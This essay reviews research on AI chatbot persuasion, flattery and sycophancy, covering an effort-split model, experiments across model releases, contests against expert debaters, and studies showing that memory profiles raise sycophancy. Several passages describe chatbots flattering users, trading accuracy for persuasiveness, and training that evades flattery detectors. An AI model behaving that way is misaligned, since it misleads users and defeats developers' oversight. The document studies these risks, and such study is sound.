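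The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. His argument is partly evolutionary. Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners, so anyone who believed everything would be exploited and would do better to stop listening. Communication can therefore last only if listeners have some way of telling good information from bad. According to the New York Journal of Books' review, Mercier holds that people have a set of mental mechanisms for deciding how much weight to give what they hear or read.

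Psychologists call this ability epistemic vigilance: checking whether a claim fits what one already knows, whether the speaker is competent, and whether the speaker has a reason to mislead. Mercier prefers "open vigilance", because the same mechanisms also let people accept good evidence. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he says people given a good argument nearly always move in its direction, though often not very far. If he is right, people should be able to resist much manipulation while still accepting honest reasons.

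People also learn about particular kinds of persuader. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe how consumers learn marketers' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. A shopper may hurry the first time a salesman says that an offer ends today. After hearing it in five shops, she recognizes the tactic and may trust the salesman less. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon predicts that people who disagree with a chatbot will find reasons to discount what it tells them, as they already do with politicians and news media they distrust.

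If users discount a share d of the chatbot's influence, its effective skill falls from k to k(1 − d). When k is 2 and d is 0.5, its effective skill is 1, and the share of effort it spends on influence falls from 80% to 50%.

This helps only if users can tell influence from help. If they discount everything the chatbot tells them by half, a falls along with k, and the chatbot still spends 80% of its effort on influence. It then influences users half as much but also helps them half as much. Simon and Altay cite evidence that people make this kind of mistake with news, where they are good at spotting false stories but too sceptical of true ones.

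Vigilance may also work less well against a chatbot than against a salesman. According to the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that people are more likely to suspect a persuasive motive when it comes to mind easily and they have mental capacity to spare. A car buyer knows the salesman wants to sell a car, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is thinking about the rash and may never have heard that companies train chatbots on thumbs-up clicks.

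Flattery is an even harder case. Simon and Altay argue that mass persuasion usually fails when it goes against what people want or value. But a chatbot that praises a man's plan to invest in his cousin's restaurant tells him something he wants to hear and already half believes. The praise fits his existing views, and he has little reason to look for a motive. People who resist unwelcome beliefs may still be easy to encourage in beliefs they like. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* makes a broader objection. The reviewer agrees that the average person is not very gullible, but doubts that deception is therefore rare or unsuccessful.

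### Correction by developers

Companies have a commercial reason to stop their chatbots from misleading people, since users who find out may complain or leave. Simon and Altay make this argument about news outlets, which they expect to lose their audiences if competitors expose them for misleading people with AI. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, which shows that a company will sometimes reverse a change it has already released. Unlike users, developers can also compare versions, commission expert reviews of answers and change what training rewards.

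But a company that judges each version by engagement will notice failures that lower engagement, as Meta did with version 12 of its characters, and miss failures that raise it. Christiano, too, expects such repairs to work only for a while.

In the effort-split model, a correction penalizes influence. The company subtracts points whenever it detects flattery or deception, so influence raises the score by less. If the penalty cancels the whole gain, the chatbot puts no effort into influence, however skilled it is. But the company has to measure influence to penalize it, and any such measure is a new proxy. If the detector is built to catch obvious praise, training may produce flattery that it misses.

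### Levelling off or only lowering

These mechanisms can all reduce harm, but the remaining harm can still grow as models improve. The table shows what happens when k doubles from 2 to 4 while a stays at 1. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| What limits influence | Average influence on users, k = 2 | Average influence on users, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.79 | 3.88 |
| Skill cannot rise above 2 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
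| Influence works in one conversation in ten | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Users discount half of it | 0.71 | 1.79 |
| A penalty cancels half of its gain in score | 1.41 | 3.58 |

Only the ceiling on skill stops influence from growing. In the other cases, influence starts lower but still more than doubles, because the protection stays the same while the chatbot improves. To hold influence at 0.71, users would have to apply a discount of 75% when k reaches 4 and 90% when k reaches 10. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on people becoming warier as chatbots become more persuasive, which is a stronger claim than that people are wary.

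A penalty reduces influence less than an equal amount of discounting does, because it changes only the chatbot's incentive. Any influence the chatbot still attempts affects the user at full strength. To keep influence at 1.41 when k doubles to 4, the company would have to raise the penalty from 50% of the gain to about 91%.

### Which claims could fail together

If the four claims were independent, one or two could be wrong and users would still be protected. The claim that persuasive skill has a ceiling is the closest to independent, because the ceiling depends on the quality of the available arguments and how firmly people hold their views. It could hold even if people talked to chatbots all day and companies corrected nothing.

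Scarce attention and user discounting are more closely linked, because both depend on trust. Suppose 10% of users have long conversations with a chatbot, and half of all users see through its influence completely. If the two traits are unrelated, 5% of users have long conversations and don't see through its influence. But people who trust a chatbot are likely to talk to it more. If everyone who has long conversations trusts the chatbot too much to see through its influence, that share is the full 10%, and other users' wariness doesn't reduce it.

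User discounting and correction by developers can also fail together, because both require someone to notice the influence. Users who don't notice it won't discount it, complain or click thumbs-down, so a company that relies on their feedback won't learn about it. Developers can avoid depending on users to notice by checking answers against standards other than the user's opinion, such as whether the claims are true.

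## Are newer models more persuasive than older ones?

The amplification argument assumes that chatbots' persuasive capability keeps rising, while the sceptics expect it to reach a ceiling. Experiments can show what has happened so far, but newer models can differ from older ones in several ways. A new chatbot may be larger, meaning that its developer used more computing power to train it to predict text, or it may have had different post-training. Most releases change both, and some also add an ability such as reasoning at length before answering. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists such reasoning among the features that earlier research has linked to persuasiveness.

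Comparing one release with the next shows the combined effect of all these changes, which is what users experience. To predict how persuasive future releases will be, it helps to know which change caused the difference. How much larger models get depends on how much computing power companies can afford. Post-training costs much less to change, and it is the stage at which companies optimize for approval.

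### Single messages

In 2024 Anthropic asked people to rate their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that persuasiveness rose with scale within model families, and that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus could match human writers with a good prompt. Newer Claude models differ from older ones in training as well as size, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

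The 2024 study behind the logarithmic law focused on model size. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, point out that it compared 24 models but showed each participant only one message, and that its most advanced models were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Coherence seemed to explain the larger models' advantage in that study, but it may not be enough in a conversation, where the model also has to answer objections and respond to what the person cares about.

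### Size in conversations

The British experiments of 2025, which tested 19 models, directly compared messages with conversations. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more.

To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models, which anyone can download and train further, the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The largest model had used about 5,000 times as much computing power as the smallest. Persuasiveness rose by 1.8 pp for each tenfold increase in computing power, or almost 7 pp from the smallest model to the largest. Including the companies' own models lowers the estimate to the 1.6 pp given earlier. At that rate, a model trained with ten times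 the computing power of the leading models of early 2025 would move people by about 12.2 pp instead of 10.6 pp.

Among models that had gone through their developers' own post-training, size hardly predicted persuasiveness. A tenfold increase in size was associated with an estimated gain of 0.3 pp (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.9). Size may still help these models, but other differences between them matter more. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 pp, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5 pp) and Grok-3 (9.1 pp), which are probably both much larger.

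### Post-training and prompts

In a head-to-head test, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are probably the same size. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* points out that this exceeds the 3.2-point gain that the researchers' statistical model predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed in post-training over those seven months, or whether the company meant to affect persuasion.

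Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models themselves, specifically to persuade. One method trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The other used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This is the best-of-n selection that Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied, with opinion change as the target instead of approval.

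Hackenburg and colleagues found that imitation made no reliable difference, but the reward model raised the open models' average effect by 2.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 7.3. It raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 to 9 points, level with the older GPT-4o. Companies' own models gained only 0.6 points, possibly because their replies to the same message vary less, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The largest gain the researchers reported from post-training was 51%.

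Prompts also affected persuasiveness. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for telling it to be as persuasive as it could, a gain of 27%. Some techniques from persuasion research, including recasting the issue in terms of the person's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Personal data about the user never added more than 1 pp.

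Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (pp) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not distinguishable from zero | +4.9 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
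| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Model size was an exception, because among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. In the effort-split model, this corresponds to skill at helping, a, rising along with skill at influence, k. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive but a less reliable source, which is closer to the case that worries defenders of the amplification argument.

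The false claims don't seem to explain why people changed their minds. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model became no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a model that makes a great many claims may run out of reliable ones.

The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 percentage points (pp), compared with 9.4 pp for the average combination. It would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 pp. Nearly 30% of this combination's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

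Dalmiere and colleagues got almost the opposite result about training methods. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise still refused instructions to write more persuasively. They then trained it on the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. Finally, they used preference optimization, showing the model pairs of arguments for the same claim and training it to favour the one that had moved readers more. To test the results, they had 835 people read either a neutral text or texts on ten issues written by GPT-4 or by the model at one of these stages.

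Training on persuasive arguments increased opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with conspiracy training alone. Preference optimization added 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The models' different starting points may explain part of the contrast with the British experiments. A model just trained on text from conspiracy websites had more room to improve by imitating good arguments than one already trained on ordinary conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues also chose their training settings for coherent output, without checking which settings made it most persuasive. With about 167 people per group, they could easily have missed a small gain. GPT-4's texts persuaded people no more than the neutral text did, which is hard to reconcile with the larger experiments. Together, the two studies show that training for persuasion can work on a small open model, but they don't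 show which method works best.

### Comparing releases

In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a senior researcher on the British experiments, suggested testing newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Chen and colleagues included both in two experiments with Americans on a $15 minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants.

In the first experiment, in August 2025, 12,988 people chatted with one of four models, watched a campaign advertisement or saw nothing relevant. The researchers measured the share of people who took the persuader's side afterwards, rather than people's average movement along a scale, so the results can't be compared with the percentage-point effects above.

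On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share by 22.4 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 20.9, GPT-4.1 by 19.0 and Grok 4 by 18.8. The advertisement raised it by 13.5. Claude also had the largest effect on the minimum wage, at 15.9 points, but on that issue Grok (12.7) ranked above GPT-4.1 (11.7). Each estimate has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points, so the order of the models below Claude is uncertain.

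The second experiment, with 6,157 people in November 2025, produced a similar ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.7 points, GPT-5 15.6, Gemini 3 14.7 and Grok 4 11.8. Comparing these scores with the August ones can't show whether models improved, because the chatbot always argued against the person's existing view in November but took the same side with everyone in August.

However, both experiments included Grok 4, so it allows a rough comparison between them. The table shows how much more persuasive the other models were than Grok 4 under each of two prompts. The plain prompt only told the model to persuade, and the information prompt told it to rely on facts and evidence.

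| Models (August, November) | Plain prompt, August | Plain prompt, November | Information prompt, August | Information prompt, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 2.3 | 10.0 | −2.9 | −2.7 |

With the plain prompt, all three companies' newer models led Grok 4 by more than their older ones had, but with the information prompt only Claude's lead grew. OpenAI's GPT-5 therefore looks like a large advance under the plain prompt and almost no change under the information prompt.

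These differences are very uncertain. The November estimates have standard errors of 2.3 to 5.4 points, and arguing against people's existing views may have suited some models better than others. Also, one model in the Gemini row is from Google's cheaper, faster line, while the other is a flagship.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. An earlier experiment involving all three researchers also suggests this. It found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and human persuasion, whereas every model Chen and colleagues tested in August 2025 beat the campaign advertisements. But three pairs of models and two issues are too few to show how fast persuasiveness is rising.

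The contest between AI and human persuaders included two more pairs: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes Opus 4.6 as consistently the best performer, which puts it ahead of Opus 4.1. The main results average the models together because the aim was to compare AI with people, not to rank the models.

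Pooling published studies doesn't settle the trend either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. Adding later studies moved the average from a slight disadvantage for AI to roughly even. According to the analysis, this may reflect how researchers used the models, since recent studies more often involved conversations and personalization. Tadepalli reads the analysis as showing that the choice of model explains part of the variation, along with format and topic. Seven studies are too few to separate the effects of factors that changed at the same time.

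Persuasiveness can also depend more on the setting than on the model. In the election experiments that Vanguard describes, chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters towards Kamala Harris by almost 4 points on a 100-point scale, but moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10. Someone who plots a trend across separate studies could easily mistake a difference between electorates for progress in AI.

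The AI Security Institute reports that persuasive capabilities increased across models released between 2022 and October 2025. But the amplification argument also depends on whether models have improved at persuasion faster than at helping. In the institute's tests, models completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. The newer GPT-4o's effect on opinions was a little over a third larger than the older version's.

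The two rates of progress can't be compared exactly, because one is measured by success rate and the other by shift in opinion. Help with software is also easy to check, so we can't infer much from the comparison about advice on marriages or careers, where Christiano expects help to lag behind. But the comparison gives no reason to think that persuasion is improving faster than everything else.

### AI against experts

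AI models can also be compared with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues held a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The top performers moved opinions by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers, moved them by 6.9 points.

The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses for doing well against the AI. They moved people by 8.3 pp, and the AI moved people 4.6 pp more (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1 pp). No individual human persuader in these experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

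Forty-three of the debaters returned after practising with a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 pp, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance, and they were still 4.1 pp behind the AI.

The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made its replies shorter and slower. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI was restricted to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

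When held to human length and speed, then, the AI was about as persuasive as a well-prepared expert. Its advantage came from fitting more into the conversation. Older chatbots could also write long replies quickly, so part of AI's lead over people doesn't come from recent progress. Beating champion debaters in 2026 doesn't by itself show how much more persuasive models have become.

### Claim density and reading time

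Hackenburg and colleagues argue that volume matters because it carries more claims. Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation. "Rents rose by 8% last year" counts as one, but "the situation is a disgrace" doesn't. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12.

The researchers compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. They plotted each group's average effect against its claim density on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling covers the same distance. A straight line fitted to the points accounted for 89% of the variation in effects (R² = 0.89). After they adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was small and not statistically significant.

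The British experiments of 2025 support the same conclusion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3 percentage point increase in persuasion.

That rate can't continue indefinitely. At 0.3 pp per claim, going from 12 claims to 37 would add 7.5 pp, but the unrestricted AI was only 4.2 pp more persuasive than the restricted one. This comparison is rough because the two projects may have counted claims differently. If the restriction affected persuasion only through the number of claims, 4.2 pp is equivalent to about 2.6 pp for each doubling of that number.

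The coached debaters fit this pattern. They made 54% more claims than before. At 2.6 percentage points (pp) per doubling, that should have added about 1.6 pp. Their measured improvement was 1.0 pp, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5 pp.

None of this proves that claims cause the persuasion, because the restriction changed the length and speed of replies as well as the number of claims. It also lowered people's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how well it understood them by about 7. However, when Hackenburg and colleagues included both the number of claims and the number of words in one statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

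Chen and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the claims explanation. The information prompt made models cite more evidence, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. When another model rated 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies, the use of sources and numbers had no relationship with opinion change. Urging people to take concrete action, such as calling their representative, had the strongest positive relationship, but that could be because chatbots urged action mainly on people they had already persuaded. The drop in GPT-5's effect comes from a randomized comparison, so it does show that asking for more evidence doesn't always make a model more persuasive.

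If the number of claims does drive persuasion, reading time could limit how persuasive an AI can be. The unrestricted AI wrote about 2,000 words per conversation, in seven replies of 294 words each. An adult reading at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute would need between eight and nine minutes to read them, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Doubling the claims by doubling the words would add 2.6 percentage points of persuasion and increase reading time to about 17 minutes. Doubling them again would add another 2.6 points and increase reading time to 34 minutes. Few people would spend that long reading the case for a policy.

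A model could also fit more claims into the same number of words. Over seven replies, the restricted AI made roughly one claim every 32 words, compared with one every 56 words for the unrestricted AI. At the restricted AI's rate, 2,000 words would hold about 64 claims, which would add roughly another 2 pp if the pattern continued that far. This is guesswork, since no group in the contest made that many claims, but it suggests that models have some limited room to become more persuasive within the same reading time.

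How firm this ceiling is depends on why claims persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. In either case, a better model could persuade more in the same time by choosing stronger claims or finding the decisive one sooner. The third possibility is that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. They could notice the number at a glance, so reading time would matter less, though further claims might soon stop impressing them.

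Accuracy doesn't seem to limit how persuasive a model can be. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.89 versus 0.75), and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A model that has run out of true claims could therefore keep persuading people with false ones.

The ceiling also applies to a single conversation of a given length. If a company trains or selects chatbots for longer sessions and more return visits, users will spend more time reading what the chatbots write. Targeting engagement could therefore raise the ceiling even if models got no better at arguing.

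### From opinions to donations

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money, rather than just change a survey answer. They offered participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Some participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The control group again had a neutral chat.

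The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who donated gave more.

The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because earlier work had found this effective for political action. The same work found that information-dense conversations, which do best at changing opinions, are less effective at getting people to act. A model's effect on people's opinions may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on what they do. The donation experiment tested only one model, so it can't show whether newer models are better at raising money than older ones. People may also be more careful with sums larger than £1.

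### A fixed test for every release

Linch (2026) writes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the persuasive ability of present-day AI is "surprisingly difficult to know" and much less well understood than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. A better answer would require someone to repeat an existing kind of experiment on every major release, with the same issues, prompts, control group and method of recruiting participants.

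Even then, participants and politics change from year to year, so each round should include an old model for comparison. Grok 4 happened to serve this purpose in Chen and colleagues' experiments. An open model would be more dependable, because researchers can keep their own copy after its developer stops offering it. GPT-5's results show why the test should use more than one prompt. At least one should ask only for ordinary help with a question, since most people don't use chatbots instructed to change their minds.

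Each new model should be tested twice, once without limits on length or speed and once with both fixed. If newer models were more persuasive only without the limits, the gains would come from producing more material, and people's reading time would eventually cap them. If newer models were also more persuasive at a fixed length, limited reading time would offer less protection. Checking the claims in each test would show whether models were becoming more persuasive and more accurate together, as the open models did with size, or more persuasive at the expense of accuracy, as happened between the two versions of GPT-4o.

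Such a test would have to be large. In the contest, 1,396 conversations with the restricted AI gave a margin of error of about 1.4 pp when researchers compared it with the unrestricted version. Ten times the computing power is expected to add 1.6 pp, which would barely exceed that margin. Halving the margin would take about four times as many conversations for each model.

The results should include every release, even those that do worse than earlier models. The AI Security Institute charts several other capabilities by the best model so far, which produces a line that can never fall. Such a chart would have left out Gemini 3, which came out two months after Claude Sonnet 4.5 but scored 14.7 points to Claude's 18.7 in Chen and colleagues' second experiment.

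## How much do personal data and memory add?

Most of the persuaders in those experiments had not interacted with the participant before. A chatbot that a nurse has used for a year may hold a record of her job, her money worries and how she reacts to disagreement. Personalization, which means adapting answers to what a system has recorded or inferred about a user, could make a chatbot more influential even if the model behind it stayed the same.

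Companies can personalize a chatbot in three ways. They can put a few facts about the user, such as age and political party, into the prompt, let the chatbot build up a profile over months of use, or train it on that one user's ratings and habits. Nearly all the experiments on persuasion test the first method.

### A few facts in a prompt

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned each person a random side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after a ten-minute debate.

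The main result was that GPT-4 with the six facts was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. The comparison is between separate debates, because GPT-4 has no opinion that a participant could shift. Suppose two people start with the same view, and one debates GPT-4 while the other debates a human. If they end up at different distances from their opponent's side, there is a 64.4% chance that the person who debated GPT-4 is closer. The figure is not the share of people who changed their minds or the share of debates that GPT-4 won.

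The figure comes from a statistical model of the odds that someone ends up agreeing more with their opponent. Those odds were 81.2% higher with personalized GPT-4 than with a human, which converts to 1.812 / (1 + 1.812), or 64.4%, where 50% would mean no difference. Converting the other results in the same way separates the effect of the personal facts from the effect of using an AI.

| Comparison | How often the first was more persuasive, without ties | 95% confidence interval |
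|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal facts, human without | 64% | 56% to 72% |
| GPT-4 without personal facts, human without | 55% | 46% to 64% |
| Human with personal facts, human without | 46% | 37% to 55% |
| GPT-4 with personal facts, GPT-4 without | 60% | 49% to 69% |

Only the last row shows what the facts added to GPT-4, and its interval includes 50%. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). Salvi and colleagues later found a calculation error and changed the P value to 0.07 in their *Author Correction* (2026). They now write that this comparison alone can't establish that personalization gives GPT-4 an extra advantage.

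Larger experiments have found little or no gain. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 the demographic and political details of 8,587 people and had it write each person a message on one of four political issues. The messages were persuasive, but any advantage over messages written without the details was within the margin of error. One possible reason, given in the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the results, is that models couldn't always reproduce the range of opinions within narrow demographic groups. A model that is wrong about what young rural graduates tend to think can't tailor an argument to them. Argyle et al. (2025) also found no evidence that tailored messages persuaded people much more than a single generic one.

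In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts point out that they tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they expect other experiments to find an advantage from using personal data. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggested looking for one in conversations instead of single messages.

In the British experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalizing conversations. The simplest was to give the model the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it. They also trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further details, including ideology, political knowledge and trust in AI. Finally, they gave the same details to the reward model that chose the most persuasive reply. Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 percentage points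 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation (9.4 points).

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence than unmatched messages. Their seven sub-studies had 1,788 participants, an average of about 255 each. If the true effect is small, experiments of that size tend to reach significance only when they overestimate it. The positive result may also have come from using personality, which may be a better guide to what persuades someone than age or party.

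Salvi and colleagues' result may not conflict with the British one. They held only 150 debates in each of the four main conditions, and their interval for the effect of personal facts includes a very small advantage. Their design may also have made personal facts more useful, because GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Knowing which argument suits the listener helps a lot when there is room for only one, whereas a chatbot with seven turns can try several and see how the person responds. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in GPT-4's writing style with and without the facts, and they suspect that the facts changed which issues it raised.

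The debate format could have mattered too. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, people tended to move towards the side the researchers had told them to argue. An opponent therefore had to overcome arguments that people had just made themselves, unlike a chatbot answering someone's question.

The British estimate deserves the most weight because it compares the same models with and without personal data and uses far more conversations. In the effort-split model, increasing skill at influence, k, from 1 to 1.05 would raise the share of effort spent on influence from 50% to 52%.

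### Memory and long use

A chatbot's memory is usually text that the product adds to the user's new question, either earlier conversations or a short profile extracted from them. Such a profile can show how someone argues, what they are proud of and what upsets them. Research on memory has mostly measured sycophancy in chatbots' responses, not the effect on users' beliefs.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations between 38 American students and a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini. Each student asked an average of 90 everyday questions. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong. Each story ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the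 user had done something wrong.

Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's past conversations, and with a memory profile extracted from those conversations. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
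| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user.

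*Recalling Too Well* (2026) supports the finding about profiles with a different test, which measures how far models depart from correct answers. Across three memory systems and five models, answers were more sycophantic when models used memory than when they were given the chat history, and much of the increase came from extracting the memories. Perhaps extraction keeps the user's opinions and drops the discussion that qualified them.

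Agreeing with a user is sometimes right, so a rise in overall agreement can overstate the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw such agreement, attributed them to 953 invented users, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

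A long conversation history had less effect than the profile. A history of about 32,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that models process) raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points when it came from one of the invented users. A conversation of the same length about mathematics, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points. When this conversation came between the profile and the message, the two together raised the rate by only 2.4 points, so a profile seems to matter most when it is close to the message.

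For the amplification argument, it matters whether these models were fitting their answers to the person or just becoming more agreeable in general. The evidence is mixed. In Jain and colleagues' advice test, the accuracy of a model's picture of a student's personality made no significant difference, and even conversations unrelated to the student made some models more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile of the wrong user had little effect, which suggests that the models were fitting their answers to the person, but a conversation with the wrong user still raised agreement.

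The evidence that models fit their answers to the user was clearer on politics. Jain and colleagues asked the students to rate, on a four-point scale, how closely two models' explanations of policies matched their own views. Past conversations made no difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, students rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when it had inferred nothing.

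Memory therefore often increases sycophancy, but developers can limit the effect. It hardly changed sycophancy in GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus, which are newer and more capable than GPT-4o Mini. Neither study compared successive generations systematically, but these results don't suggest that memory becomes more harmful as models improve. OpenAI likewise reported after its flattery episode that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase.

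These tests leave out much of what happens in long use. The students talked to the chatbot for two weeks, but the researchers generated the test answers afterwards, so no student acted on the advice. The users in the Meta study were synthetic. Neither study followed how a product's memory grows as the user responds to earlier answers.

### Training on one user's feedback

A user-specific reward model predicts what one person likes, rather than what people like on average, as an ordinary reward model does. It can therefore reward a tactic that works on that person even if it wouldn't work on people in general.

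Suppose three users rate a plain answer and three answers that each use a different tactic. Each user strongly likes one tactic and dislikes the other two, and all three users mildly like the plain answer. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 9 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| Urgency | −3 | 9 | −3 | 1 |
| Appeals to authority | −3 | −3 | 9 | 1 |
| Plain answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

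A chatbot that must give everyone the same kind of answer does best with a plain one, which scores 2. With a separate reward for each user, it praises Ana, hurries Ben and cites authorities to Cleo, and scores 9 with each of them, even though its skill at each tactic hasn't changed.

In general, if r_u(y) is user u's rating of answer y, then

average over u of [max over y of r_u(y)] ≥ max over y of [average over u of r_u(y)].

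The left side is the best score a chatbot can reach by choosing an answer for each user separately, and the right side is the best it can reach with one answer for all users. They are equal when one answer is best for everyone. The danger of individual training therefore depends on how much people differ in what sways them. The experiments with personal facts suggest that age, political party and similar details reveal little about those differences, but a person's reactions over hundreds of conversations could reveal much more.

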